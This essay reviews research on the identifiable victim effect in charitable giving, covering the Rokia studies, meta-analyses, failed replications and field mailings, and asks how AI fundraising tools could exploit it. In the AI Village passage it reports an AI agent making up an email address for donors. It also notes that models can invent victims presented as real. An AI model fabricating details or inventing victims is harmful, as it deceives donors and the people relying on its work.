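# How AI persuasion systems could exploit the identifiable victim effect at scale

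## The identifiable victim effect and the steps of an AI-run appeal

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, identified victim than to unidentified or statistical victims with the same need. Researchers often introduce it with the story of Jessica McClure. In October 1987, the 18-month-old fell into a well in Midland, Texas, and got stuck 22 feet below the ground (ABC News, *Baby Jessica*, 2007). Rescuers took 58 hours to free her, while much of the country watched on television. Strangers sent her family more than $700,000. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (1997), the first systematic study of the effect, Jenni and Loewenstein remarked that similar resources spent on preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives, though they gave no calculation.

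It is not entirely clear what the money was for. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) says people sent it for the rescue effort, but the 1997 paper places the gifts in the months after the rescue. The later date fits better with what became of the money, since a trust fund of up to $800,000 was waiting for her when she turned 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An epilogue to 87 rescue saga* (2011). If the later date is right, much of the money arrived too late to help get her out of the well.

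The economist Thomas Schelling had described the pattern almost twenty years earlier in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, a 1968 essay on the value of public spending that lowers the risk of death. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, credits the essay with introducing the term "value of statistical life", which governments now routinely use in cost-benefit analysis. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her." Then he imagined a news report that without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. He thought few readers would shed a tear or donate.

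### Related terms

An identified victim is presented as a particular person, usually by name, age, picture or story. Readers know statistical victims only as a number or a category. Schelling's two cases also differ in how many people need help, because he compared one girl with an unstated number of hospital patients. People who would give to the girl might therefore be responding to the details about her, or simply to the fact that she is one person.

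Psychologists distinguish the identifiable victim effect from the singularity effect, which is the tendency to give more help to one victim than to a group with the same need. Suppose a charity mails out four versions of a letter. Two are about a single child and two are about eight children, and one of each pair includes names and photographs. The charity could find either effect without the other. The identifiable victim effect occurs if the letter about the named child raises more money than the one about the anonymous child, and the singularity effect occurs if it raises more than the one about the eight named children.

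Compassion fade is the decline of feeling and helping as the number of victims shown rises. To test for it, the charity would need to send letters about different numbers of children, such as one, two, eight and a hundred. Compassion fatigue is the decline of feeling and helping after repeated exposure to suffering or to appeals. To test for that, the charity would have to write to the same people month after month. The difference matters for AI because software that turns every cause into a story about one child may avoid compassion fade within each letter but produce so many letters that compassion fatigue sets in.

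### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein listed four differences between identified and statistical victims, any of which they thought might explain why people respond to the two differently.

Vividness is the obvious possible explanation for the effect. Television viewers saw Jessica's picture and her tearful parents, and followed the rescue as it happened. Certainty is another possible explanation. Jessica was sure to die if nobody acted, whereas statistical deaths are only probable, and people tend to give extra weight to certain outcomes. Timing might also matter. People usually decide about an identified victim after the harmful event (*ex post*, in the paper's terms) and about statistical victims before it (*ex ante*), and they give more weight to blame and responsibility once the event has happened.

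The remaining candidate is the victim's share of the reference group, the set of people among whom one counts the victims. If 120 people will die in plane crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly. Once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people on board, the reference group is the people on that plane, and the victims are 120 out of 120. An identified victim is a reference group of one, so saving her means saving everyone at risk.

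To separate the causes, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these respects. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to act in each scenario, and another 41 compared the paired scenarios directly. The most common answer was that both scenarios mattered equally, except on the question about the reference group. There, 44 of the raters gave a higher score to a program that would prevent all 25 yearly deaths at one highway interchange than to a program that would prevent 25 of the country's 50,000 yearly traffic deaths. Only 13 rated the second program higher. People who compared the two programs directly showed the same preference, which suggests that they endorsed it on reflection.

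Certainty had some support, but only among the raters. Of these, 26 put certain deaths ahead of uncertain ones and 6 did the reverse. When people compared the cases directly, the preference mostly disappeared. Timing had the opposite of the expected effect, with raters somewhat keener to prevent a poisoning than to treat one. Vividness had no detectable effect: 8 raters favored a young secretary on her way to visit her parents, 13 favored an anonymous accident victim, and 64 scored them the same.

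The vividness result surprised the researchers, so they tried harder to find an effect in a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. Participants read a realistic news story about someone trapped in a garage after an earthquake. Some versions said only "a man" or "a woman", others gave an age, a job and quotes from relatives, and others added a photograph. Support for an expensive measure to protect the victim did not differ reliably between versions. Readers who saw a photograph reported caring slightly less, though that gap could easily be chance. Certainty and timing made no reliable difference either. The effect of the reference group was again in the expected direction. A project that would save two lives got higher priority when the story counted them among 4 deaths than among 1,700, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

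The same visitors did show the overall effect when all four differences were present together. They said they would feel more responsible for a poisoned child they had refused to treat than for an anonymous child who died because they had refused a screening program, even though the treatment and the program each had a 0.1% chance of saving a life.

The 1997 tests supported the reference group fairly well, certainty weakly, and vividness and timing not at all. These were small studies of imaginary cases in which nobody gave any money, and Jenni and Loewenstein accepted that a more compelling victim might have produced a vividness effect. Small and Loewenstein later doubted that the reference group fully explained the effect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the common worry that AI is dangerous because it can supply unlimited vivid detail, since the one careful early attempt to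 isolate vividness found no benefit. The reference group, as Jenni and Loewenstein pointed out, is largely a matter of framing, and any writer can choose whether to present four children as a share of one family or of a continent.

### How to read the numbers

In later experiments, researchers asked people for real donations. The best known of these experiments featured Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Researchers usually summarize such work with an effect size, such as *d* or *r*. The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual results spread around the average. If one letter brings in an average of $2.40 per reader, another brings in $2.00, and individual gifts have a standard deviation of $2, then *d* is 0.40 divided by 2, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The measure *r* is a correlation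 ranging from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For small effects, *d* is about twice *r*, so an *r* of 0.1 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. A narrow interval, such as −0.02 to 0.03, is compatible only with a tiny effect or none, but a wide one, such as −0.3 to 0.5, is also compatible with much larger effects in either direction.

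### The steps of an AI-run appeal

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on text to write and converse. Developers first train it to predict how a text continues, then to follow instructions, such as a request to write a letter. It writes one small piece of text at a time. An AI persuasion system is software that uses AI models to make, tailor, deliver or test messages meant to change what people believe or do.

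Charities have begun to use AI for some of these steps. Winyard, policy director of the UK's fundraising regulator, listed drafting, data analysis, image-making and automated replies to donors among the uses they are exploring, in *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising* (October 2026). Lake (2026), in *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically*, reported a UK survey in which most of the use was experimental. The survey's headline figures come from just 118 respondents.

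Every appeal of this kind starts with a victim. Charities chose victims to feature long before AI, and Jenni and Loewenstein mention the "poster child" of multiple sclerosis campaigns and the life stories in appeals against malnutrition. Without AI, a charity has to find a real person who is willing to appear and then check the story. A language model can search case records for a suitable person, or it can invent one who is presented to the reader as real. Inventing a victim takes a model seconds, which is useful to criminals who run fake charities. In a YouGov survey of 2,097 people in the UK, described in Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026), 69% found it unacceptable even for legitimate charities to use AI to create fictional stories or images showing the types of people they help, and 12% found it acceptable. Opposition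 fell to 44% for AI-written stories based on real people's experiences and checked by a person.

The saving is easiest to see in the writing step. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes an experiment on donation appeals that used 600 short social media posts for six cancer charities. Sixteen students and graduates trained in behavioral science wrote half of them, about nineteen each. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other half from the same brief instructions, and could have written thousands more.

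Image generators can make a picture of a person from a description alone, so a picture no longer shows that the person in it exists. The UK's Fundraising Regulator recommends that charities publish a policy on their use of AI, particularly where donors could mistake generated images, video or sound for real people or situations.

Tailoring means fitting an appeal to what the sender knows about its reader. Charities have long done this roughly, for instance by writing differently to regular and lapsed donors. Finer tailoring requires more writing. Caffier and colleagues divided readers into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and the human writers alone produced 288 tailored posts, two versions per group for each of six charities. They note that a language model can fit a message to each recipient "at virtually no cost", but describe earlier research on whether tailoring raises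 more money as mixed.

Conversation was the most expensive step, since a person on the telephone or at the door can talk to only one donor at a time. The College of William & Mary had more than 30,000 donors in a year but only enough staff for meaningful contact with about 10,000, its head of fundraising said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025). The college now uses an AI fundraiser called Wren, which exchanges texts and emails with donors and answers their questions. Givzey, the company behind Wren, says its AI fundraisers brought in $2 million for 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, and it has since claimed more than $20 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*. Both figures are self-reported, with no comparison group to show what the same donors would have given anyway. Much of the early use was by universities writing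 to their graduates, which is very different from an appeal for a child in danger.

The last step is to test versions of the appeal against each other and keep the one that works best. Small and Loewenstein ran a simple test by hand in 2003, giving 234 people in Pittsburgh one of two letters from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letters were identical except that in one the charity had already chosen the family it would help, and in the other it had yet to choose. AI makes it easy to write two hundred versions instead of two, but not to find the very large number of readers needed to detect small differences between them.

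A public experiment called the AI Village combined most of these steps. Its organizers gave a computer to each of four AI agents, models that can operate one by themselves, and asked them to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* recounts that over 30 days in 2025, the agents picked Helen Keller International, opened a donation page, wrote posts and made images. They raised $1,481 for that charity and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. They also spent hours failing to share files, and one wrote a thank-you email to donors and then made up an address to send it to.

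The organizers repeated the exercise in 2026 with more capable models. The agents built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations had come from people following the experiment and fewer people followed the second one. The agents aimed most of their 2026 promotion at other AIs.

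## The experiments on identified victims and what happened when they were repeated

In 2003, Small and Loewenstein ran two experiments with real money instead of hypothetical cases. They reasoned that any personal detail about a victim may itself attract sympathy. Someone who gives more to a named seven-year-old girl than to an anonymous person might just care more about children. So they gave people no identifying details about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen, either by chance or by a charity.

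In the laboratory version, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in paper tokens, then drew cards that left half of them with nothing. Each student who kept the money could give some of it to one who had lost it, known to them only by a number. Some students drew that number just before deciding how much to give, and others just afterwards. Those who drew it first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the rest. The share who gave nothing was similar (15% and 19%), but 46% of the first group gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the second.

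The Habitat for Humanity experiment tested the same idea by giving a letter to people in airports and shopping centers who had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. The letter described four needy families without naming them or saying which one would get the house. Readers gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it had yet to choose (*d* ≈ 0.26). About 70% of the first group gave something, compared with 57% of the second.

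The results are weaker than the design. The difference in gifts to Habitat only just reached statistical significance. In the laboratory, the researchers assigned whole groups of about ten students to one version or the other, so a few unusually generous groups could have produced much of the difference. If the effect is real, though, it does not depend on vivid detail, because the few words that raised gifts to Habitat added no such detail.

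### Rokia and the statistics

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) took the opposite approach by fully identifying a victim. On and around a university campus in Pennsylvania, they paid people five one-dollar bills to answer questions about technology products, then gave them an envelope and a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One letter had a picture of Rokia and a brief description of her. Another listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and a 42% fall in Zambia's maize production since 2000. Both texts came from the charity's website.

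Three of the four studies varied what people read or did before they decided. These were the average gifts, out of a possible $5:

| Study | What came with or before the request | To Rokia | To statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (121 people) | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | A lesson about the identifiable victim effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third (159 people) | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
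| Third | The statistics, added to Rokia's letter | $1.43 | – |
| Fourth (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth | Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

When people read only one letter, Rokia received more than twice as much as the statistical victims. In the first study the gap was a *d* of nearly 0.9, which is a very large effect for a change of letter.

The lesson was a short paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as the example. After reading it, people gave Rokia less than half as much and gave the statistical victims almost the same amount as before. Small and colleagues wrote that insight "seems to breed callousness" in this situation, since the lesson made giving more consistent only by reducing it.

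Readers may also have taken the lesson as a hint that Rokia was getting too much, and given less to please the experimenter. The researchers tested this explanation in the second study, with 99 people. Half read that people react *more* strongly to individuals, and half read that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and all four average gifts fell between $1.00 and $1.43. This makes the hint a less likely explanation, but everyone in the study received one of the two lessons, and both might have made people wary of emotional appeals.

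Charities tend to remember the third study, in which adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced donations by about 40%, even though it gave readers more reasons to donate. Perhaps the figures made readers stop and think, which reduced their sympathy, or perhaps a two-dollar gift looked pointless when millions of people were hungry.

To separate these, Small and colleagues gave people in the fourth study a task unrelated to hunger. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". People who had done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as people who had written about their feelings, though neither task involved the number of victims. Every group did a task, so the study cannot strictly show whether arithmetic lowered gifts or feelings raised them. It is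 more likely that arithmetic lowered them, since the $2.34 that the feelings group gave is close to what people gave Rokia in the other studies without either task.

Small and colleagues explain these results with two ways of thinking, one fast and emotional and the other slow and deliberate. A single child sets off a quick emotional reaction, which deliberation can weaken. Statistics set off hardly any emotion, so deliberation has little to weaken, and it does not create any. The researchers add that deliberation can sometimes make people more generous, citing an experiment on subsidies for AIDS drugs. In it, liberals were less willing to help patients they blamed for their illness, but only when a distracting task kept them from thinking carefully.

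The direct evidence that sympathy drove the gifts is weak. In the first study, participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, how responsible they felt for helping, and how appropriate it was to give. Readers of Rokia's letter did not score reliably higher than readers of the statistics. Small and colleagues instead cite the correlation between feelings and gifts, which was stronger among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (*r* = 0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). With about 30 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

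### One child or eight

Rokia differed from the statistical victims in number as well as in identity, just as Schelling's girl differed from his hospital patients. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov varied the two separately in 2005. They told a little over 100 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless someone raised enough money for an expensive drug. In half the versions, the students also learned each child's name and age and saw a picture.

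Participants offered the most for the single identified child. Identifying the children did not raise offers in the same way when there were eight of them, and offers were no higher for one anonymous child than for eight. This evidence suggests that a name and a face increase offers only when they belong to one person. The offers were hypothetical, but Kogut and Ritov found a similar pattern in another study with real money.

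They also measured distress, the reader's own discomfort such as feeling worried, upset and sad, separately from empathic concern, which is sympathy and compassion for the child. The single identified child caused the most distress, and this partly accounted for the larger offers, whereas empathic concern showed no clear relationship with how much people offered. This suggests that some people give to make themselves feel better, a less flattering explanation than the usual one. The Rokia experiments could not have distinguished distress from empathic concern because they combined upset, sympathy and moral duty in a single score.

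In a second paper that year, Kogut and Ritov let some people give to the single child, to the group, or to both. These people gave similar amounts to each. They were less likely to give than people who saw only one request, and they gave less on average. As with Rokia and the statistics, comparison seems to have reduced giving to the identified victim without increasing giving to the others.

### What 41 comparisons add up to

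In 2016, Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis that took a weighted average of 41 comparisons between identified victims and unidentified or statistical ones. The average correlation (*r*) was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. That is a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations (*d*). If people have $5 to give away and their gifts have a standard deviation of $2, an effect of this size would raise the average gift by 20 cents. The first Rokia study had found a difference of $1.66.

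The overall average combines different results for individuals and groups. Comparisons that featured a single identified victim had an average *r* of 0.10. Those that featured an identified group averaged −0.09, so identifying a group if anything reduced giving, but that estimate came from only eight comparisons and the true effect could be zero. This pattern fits Kogut and Ritov's finding, as expected, since their own studies were among those pooled.

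Lee and Feeley also describe the effect as reliable mainly for a photographed child who is poor, is not to blame for it, and needs money, a popular description with weak evidence behind it. The average effect was 0.07 and statistically significant with photographs, and 0.01 and not significant without them, but the difference between these averages was well within what chance would produce. Of the 15 such characteristics Lee and Feeley checked, only the number of identified victims made a clearly significant difference.

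One reason to think 0.05 is too low is that Lee and Feeley included some comparisons in which the original researchers had tried to get rid of the effect. For instance, they included both halves of the first Rokia study, including the readers who had just been taught about the effect. Someone estimating how well an ordinary appeal works would leave those readers out. Lee and Feeley also excluded the 2003 experiments by Small and Loewenstein, which did not meet their definition of a victim.

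That estimate may be too high because of publication bias. Small studies that find an effect are easier to publish than small studies that find nothing, so an average of published results tends to exaggerate the effect. Lee and Feeley checked for this by plotting each result against its precision, and saw no serious lopsidedness. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalyzed the same studies with methods that estimate and correct for the bias. They found moderate evidence of publication bias and an average *r* of 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004, according to a signed 2024 peer review by Gilad Feldman, a psychologist. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The three studies best able to detect an effect had all found almost nothing, including one with 12,802 participants and an *r* of 0.004.

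The interval looks very precise partly because the method averages over statistical models with an effect and models without one. Here the models without an effect fitted so much better that they pulled both the average and the interval toward zero. If the effect exists in some settings and not in others, 0.002 is not a good estimate for every setting.

The original experiments were small, which makes the concern about bias more plausible. With 30 people per group, as in the first Rokia study, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is above roughly 0.7. For a *d* of 0.1, they need about 1,570 people per group to have the same chance. If the true effect is small, any study of 120 people that finds it must have overestimated it.

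### The failed replications

FORRT, an organization that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. In August 2026, its page on *Sympathy and callousness* recorded one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments, by Maier and colleagues, and classed it as failed. Maier and colleagues estimated a partial eta squared of zero, with an interval up to 0.003. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in gifts that the choice of victim explains, and it was 0.06 in the first Rokia study. The top of the new interval corresponds to an *r* of about 0.055, so the result is compatible with the small average that Lee and Feeley reported but very hard to reconcile with the claim that showing an identified child doubles donations.

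It also casts doubt on the finding that teaching people about the effect makes them less generous. In the original study, the lesson lowered gifts to Rokia to about the level of gifts to statistical victims. If Rokia has no advantage to begin with, the lesson can't remove one. The finding might still hold for appeals that do work through emotion, but it comes from small studies on one campus and should be tested again before anyone designs warnings for donors around it.

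FORRT's page on *The "identified victim" effect* has a similar entry for Kogut and Ritov. Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with a much larger sample. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had set in advance. Participants read the story of the expensive drug, with the original photographs slightly distorted to protect the children's identities, and imagined that they had just earned $5. Neither the number of children, one or eight, nor whether the children were identified made a detectable difference to participants' offers, distress or sympathy.

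Majumder and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in how they measured the offers. The students in Jerusalem could name any sum, but the Americans had to choose a round number from $0 to $5. The Americans offered around $3 on average and many chose the maximum, so offers had limited room to rise for an especially moving child.

The replication did find one effect of identification, but in an unexpected direction, since giving the children names and a nationality could reduce what people offered. Some versions said that the children were American and others that they were Russian, with names to match. People offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (*d* = 0.24) or for children they knew nothing about (*d* = 0.19).

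Feldman helped to write both replications and acknowledges that some people might see this as a conflict of interest. He writes that he had hoped to find a solid phenomenon and changed his mind because of the results. His review lists more than a dozen recent papers with mixed or negative findings, including three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 people in total, in which identifying the victim had no overall effect. He also lists a later paper by Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, with the conclusion that the effect is "contextual and much weaker than originally thought". But in one of the listed papers, by Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker, adding a photograph did increase donations.

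### What else differed between the letters

Before these replications, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had pointed out a more basic problem with the Rokia experiments. The two letters differed in at least four ways besides whether they identified a victim. Only Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help. It was also about a child, while the other letter gave a bulleted list of statistics that covered adults too. Any of these differences could have increased donations.

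They ran two experiments to deal with such problems. In the first, 924 Americans read an appeal from a fictional charity called Helping Hands. The appeal was about one poor single mother named Ruth, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or both Ruth and the millions. The mothers lived in either the United States or Kenya. Participants had entered a draw for $50 and said how much of it they would donate if they won.

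The second experiment, with 1,085 people, stayed closer to the original. The researchers used Rokia's story but changed the setting from Mali to Kenya because of the fighting in Mali. For half the readers, they replaced her name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya" and kept the rest of the wording. They showed each text with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. They used photographs of three different children in case one was unusually appealing.

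Neither experiment produced a significant difference between one victim and many, whether in feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or support for policies. The photograph made no difference either, much as in Jenni and Loewenstein's earthquake story twenty years earlier. Hart and colleagues caution that they had changed the wording and the way of donating, and that people filling in a survey at home may pay less attention than people on a campus with an experimenter nearby. They also calculated that they could reliably detect only an effect of 0.11 or more, twice Lee and Feeley's average.

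I would not conclude from this that Rokia's letter was no better than the statistics.

Hart and colleagues compared a story about one girl with the same story about many girls. Small and colleagues compared a story with a list of bullet points, so the narrative form, rather than the identified victim, may well have raised the extra money. The distinction matters little to a charity, but it matters for judging what AI adds, because a language model can turn any list of bullet points into a story, including one about a whole village, without naming or inventing anybody.

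### When single cases lower support for policies

A single victim may be the wrong choice for people who want a new law or a bigger public program, because they need votes and public support more than donations. Hart and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar on news about poverty in the United States. People who had read about one poor person supported welfare programs less than people who had read about poverty across the country. In an earlier study, Hart gave people a news story about the danger of climate change to either one polar bear or many. People who read about many bears supported climate policies more, although the two groups were equally willing to change their own habits.

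One explanation is that readers blame the individual victim. A story about one poor man leads them to ask what he did wrong, while a national poverty rate makes them think about the economy. Hart and colleagues cite studies in which such blame also reduced help for the individual. Blame can hardly explain the findings on polar bears, though, and their cause remains unclear.

Hart and colleagues measured support for policies in both of their experiments, partly to settle whether single cases reduce political support, and found no difference between one victim and many. Where the victims lived did matter, as Americans were far more willing to back government help for single mothers in the United States than for those in Kenya. So the evidence that single cases harm political causes is about as inconsistent as the evidence that they help charities. Still, it gives campaigners little reason to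 expect that a tool for producing sad stories about individuals would win them a vote in Congress.

### Real letters to real donors

The best evidence for the effect comes from outside the laboratory. In *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving?*, Sudhir, Roy and Cherian (2016) randomly varied the wording of fundraising letters to about 185,000 people in India who had never given to HelpAge India, a charity for the elderly that Cherian ran. A letter about a named individual raised 110% more than one about an unnamed group, according to the journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Carefully choosing your words in a fundraising appeal can increase donations* (2016).

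Donations were also 55% higher when the beneficiary shared the reader's religion, and 33% higher when the letter said the person had fallen into poverty than when it didn't describe their past. Presenting the yearly donation as a monthly amount instead of a daily one raised them by 66%. All the changes together raised donations by 300%.

A second experiment involved more than 100,000 past donors. The percentage gains were smaller, though Sudhir and colleagues report that the extra money was still substantial. Roy suggests that the right words stir as much additional emotion in past donors as in strangers, but that strangers start with much less sympathy for the cause, so the same increase is larger as a percentage.

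Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis covered work up to 2015, before these results appeared, so the reanalysis omits them too. This is a serious gap because the two Indian mailings together reached far more people than the largest study included.

Another large mailing, reported by Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, went to 25,797 people who had already given to a charity. The letter about one identifiable victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about a statistical victim.

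### Why the results may differ

Whether the money was real may explain some of the difference between these results, but not all of it. Sudhir and colleagues counted actual donations, and Small and colleagues let people keep whatever they did not give. Majumder and colleagues asked about an imaginary $5, and Hart and colleagues about a prize that hardly anyone would win. Promising money in a survey costs nothing, so people may promise about the same to everybody. Lee and Feeley's figures slightly support this explanation, with an average *r* of 0.08 for actual gifts of money. But Lesner and Rasmussen also used real donations and found no significant effect, while Kogut and Ritov's second study found one even though the students only imagined donating.

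Much of the contradiction may arise because very few strangers respond to a fundraising letter. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 people give after reading about a group and 2 in 1,000 after reading about a named person. The number of donors doubles, but *r* is only about 0.013 because almost nobody gives in either case. With 90,000 letters of each kind, the charity would have about 180 donors instead of 90, a difference much too large to be chance. In an experiment with 1,000 people, an effect with the same *r* would be too small to detect.

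So a gain of 110% and a correlation close to zero can both be correct. A psychologist studying how people think about victims can reasonably call an *r* of 0.013 negligible, but someone who sends millions of messages at almost no cost will care more about the doubled income. This is the main reason not to dismiss the effect when software sends the messages, even if the skeptics are right about its average size.

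The results may also differ because of what each study compared. Sudhir and colleagues compared a named individual with an unnamed group, which changes both whether the victims are identified and how many there are, so the 110% difference could come from the identifiable victim effect, the singularity effect or both. Hart and colleagues kept their stories as similar as they could, which might have produced a smaller difference.

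The Indian results suggest that past donors also differ from strangers. Lesner and Rasmussen wrote only to past donors, who already knew what the charity did and presumably approved of it.

*The effect of effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2015) reports on another mailing to past donors, from the charity Freedom from Hunger. The letters told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some also included scientific evidence that the program worked. On average, the evidence changed neither the likelihood of a gift nor its size, but this average hid opposite reactions. People who had previously made large gifts responded well to the evidence, and people who had made small ones responded badly. *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by the poverty research center J-PAL, suggests that the evidence distracted small donors from the emotional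 message. Small and colleagues believed something similar had happened to Rokia's readers. If this explanation is right, a sender who knows how much each person gave last time could leave the evidence out of letters to small donors.

Finally, a name in India can signal a person's religion and caste. Sudhir and colleagues found that appeals for a victim who shared the donor's religion raised half as much again as the basic letter. Deshpande and Spears, in *Who Is the Identifiable Victim?*, ran an online experiment with Indian participants for this reason. They note that people often feel little sympathy for low-ranking groups and may even feel disgust toward stigmatized ones, in which case identifying the victim could put donors off. The lower offers for Russian children in the American replication are consistent with this. Small and Loewenstein tried to avoid this problem in 2003 by telling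 people nothing about the victim. Much of the disagreement since then may concern which victims researchers chose to identify, and to whom.

A larger version of Kogut and Ritov's four-way comparison, mailed to people who have never given to the charity, would help resolve this. If a name raised the response rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, researchers would need to send about 80,000 letters for each of the four versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few researchers can pay for 320,000 letters. A company that sends appeals by email could run the same test far more cheaply and keep the result private.

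## What happens as victims and appeals multiply

The Rokia letters compared one girl with millions of hungry people, but giving may start to fall as soon as there is a second child. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students an appeal about Rokia, about a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or about both. They later extended the comparison to eight children. These were the average gifts, in Swedish kronor:

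| Study | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined gifts (208 students) | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Real gifts (168 students) | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Real gifts, with sensors on the face (107 students) | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined gifts, unrelated children (131 students, with the next row) | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Imagined gifts, children of one family | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

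With real money, the decline is much smaller. Students who had 70 kronor (about $10) to give or keep gave only 3 kronor less to two children than to one. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a decrease but not an increase. The study with sensors is more convincing because the same students responded to one, two and eight children. They gave 14% less in total to eight children than to one, or about a tenth as much per child.

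The sensors measured activity in the muscle that pulls the cheeks back in a smile. It was most active when students looked at one child, and much less active when they looked at two or eight. The change in this muscle's activity statistically accounted for the fall in gifts. The muscle used for frowning showed no reliable trend. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that a single child makes people feel good about helping, and that this feeling fades as the number of children rises. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kogut and Ritov's finding that distress partly explained the larger offers to a single child.

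*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts and colleagues, 2019) found the same decline after pooling 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. Larger groups of victims received less help, in both people's stated intentions and their actions. The samples averaged only about 140 people, though, so publication bias could have inflated the result, as it seems to have done for the identifiable victim effect. Hart and colleagues, with far larger samples, found no difference between one mother, five mothers and millions.

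### Why giving might fall

One explanation is that attention is limited. People can picture one child as a whole person, but when eight children compete for attention, none makes much of an impression. If so, presenting the eight as a single unit should increase offers. When Västfjäll and colleagues showed the children in one photograph and called them a family, offers returned to the level for a single child. However, each version had only about 26 readers, and they also thought the family of eight needed more help than eight unrelated children did, which may be why they offered more.

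People may also be able to feel a great deal for a large group but stop themselves. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue that people expect a group's needs to be expensive or overwhelming, so they suppress their feelings in advance. They showed 120 American students either one child or eight from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half knew that the researchers would later ask how much they would donate. Students who did not expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Among those who did expect it, compassion for the eight was lower, and the difference between one child and eight was not significant.

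In a second experiment, 60 students used a slider to show how upset they felt from moment to moment. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions felt less for larger groups. Their feelings for eight children did not rise and then fall, so they seem to have prevented the emotion rather than suppressed it afterwards. In a third experiment, Cameron and Payne told some students to damp down their emotions and others to let themselves feel them, and only the first group felt less for many victims than for one.

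The first of these experiments did not replicate. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated it online with 1,177 Americans. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been warned about a donation question. The warning may not have worked well, since a third of those warned said they had not expected the question, and more than half of those not warned said they had. But when the researchers grouped people by what they had expected, those who expected to be asked felt more compassion.

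The replication is also a problem for the attention explanation, because it found no compassion fade to explain. Hypothetical donations did not differ reliably between one child and eight. Slovic and Västfjäll, two of the explanation's main supporters, helped run the replication.

A gift may also seem to matter less when many people need help. In the pooled studies, larger groups reduced both the good feeling people expected from giving and the difference they thought a gift would make. Butts and colleagues found no significant effect on empathic concern. So people may care just as much about eight children as about one, but feel less able to help them.

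Individual experiments support this only weakly. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, asked 168 people in Bonn to imagine giving to one or five children out of a hundred in need. People who thought their money would improve the children's lives offered more, but the number of children changed neither this belief nor the offers. A second study, in Oregon, used real money. Adding background statistics slightly lowered people's sense that their gift mattered, but hardly changed gifts to an identified victim, which averaged $2.76 without the statistics and $2.71 with them. In the earlier study of gifts to Rokia, statistics had sharply reduced giving.

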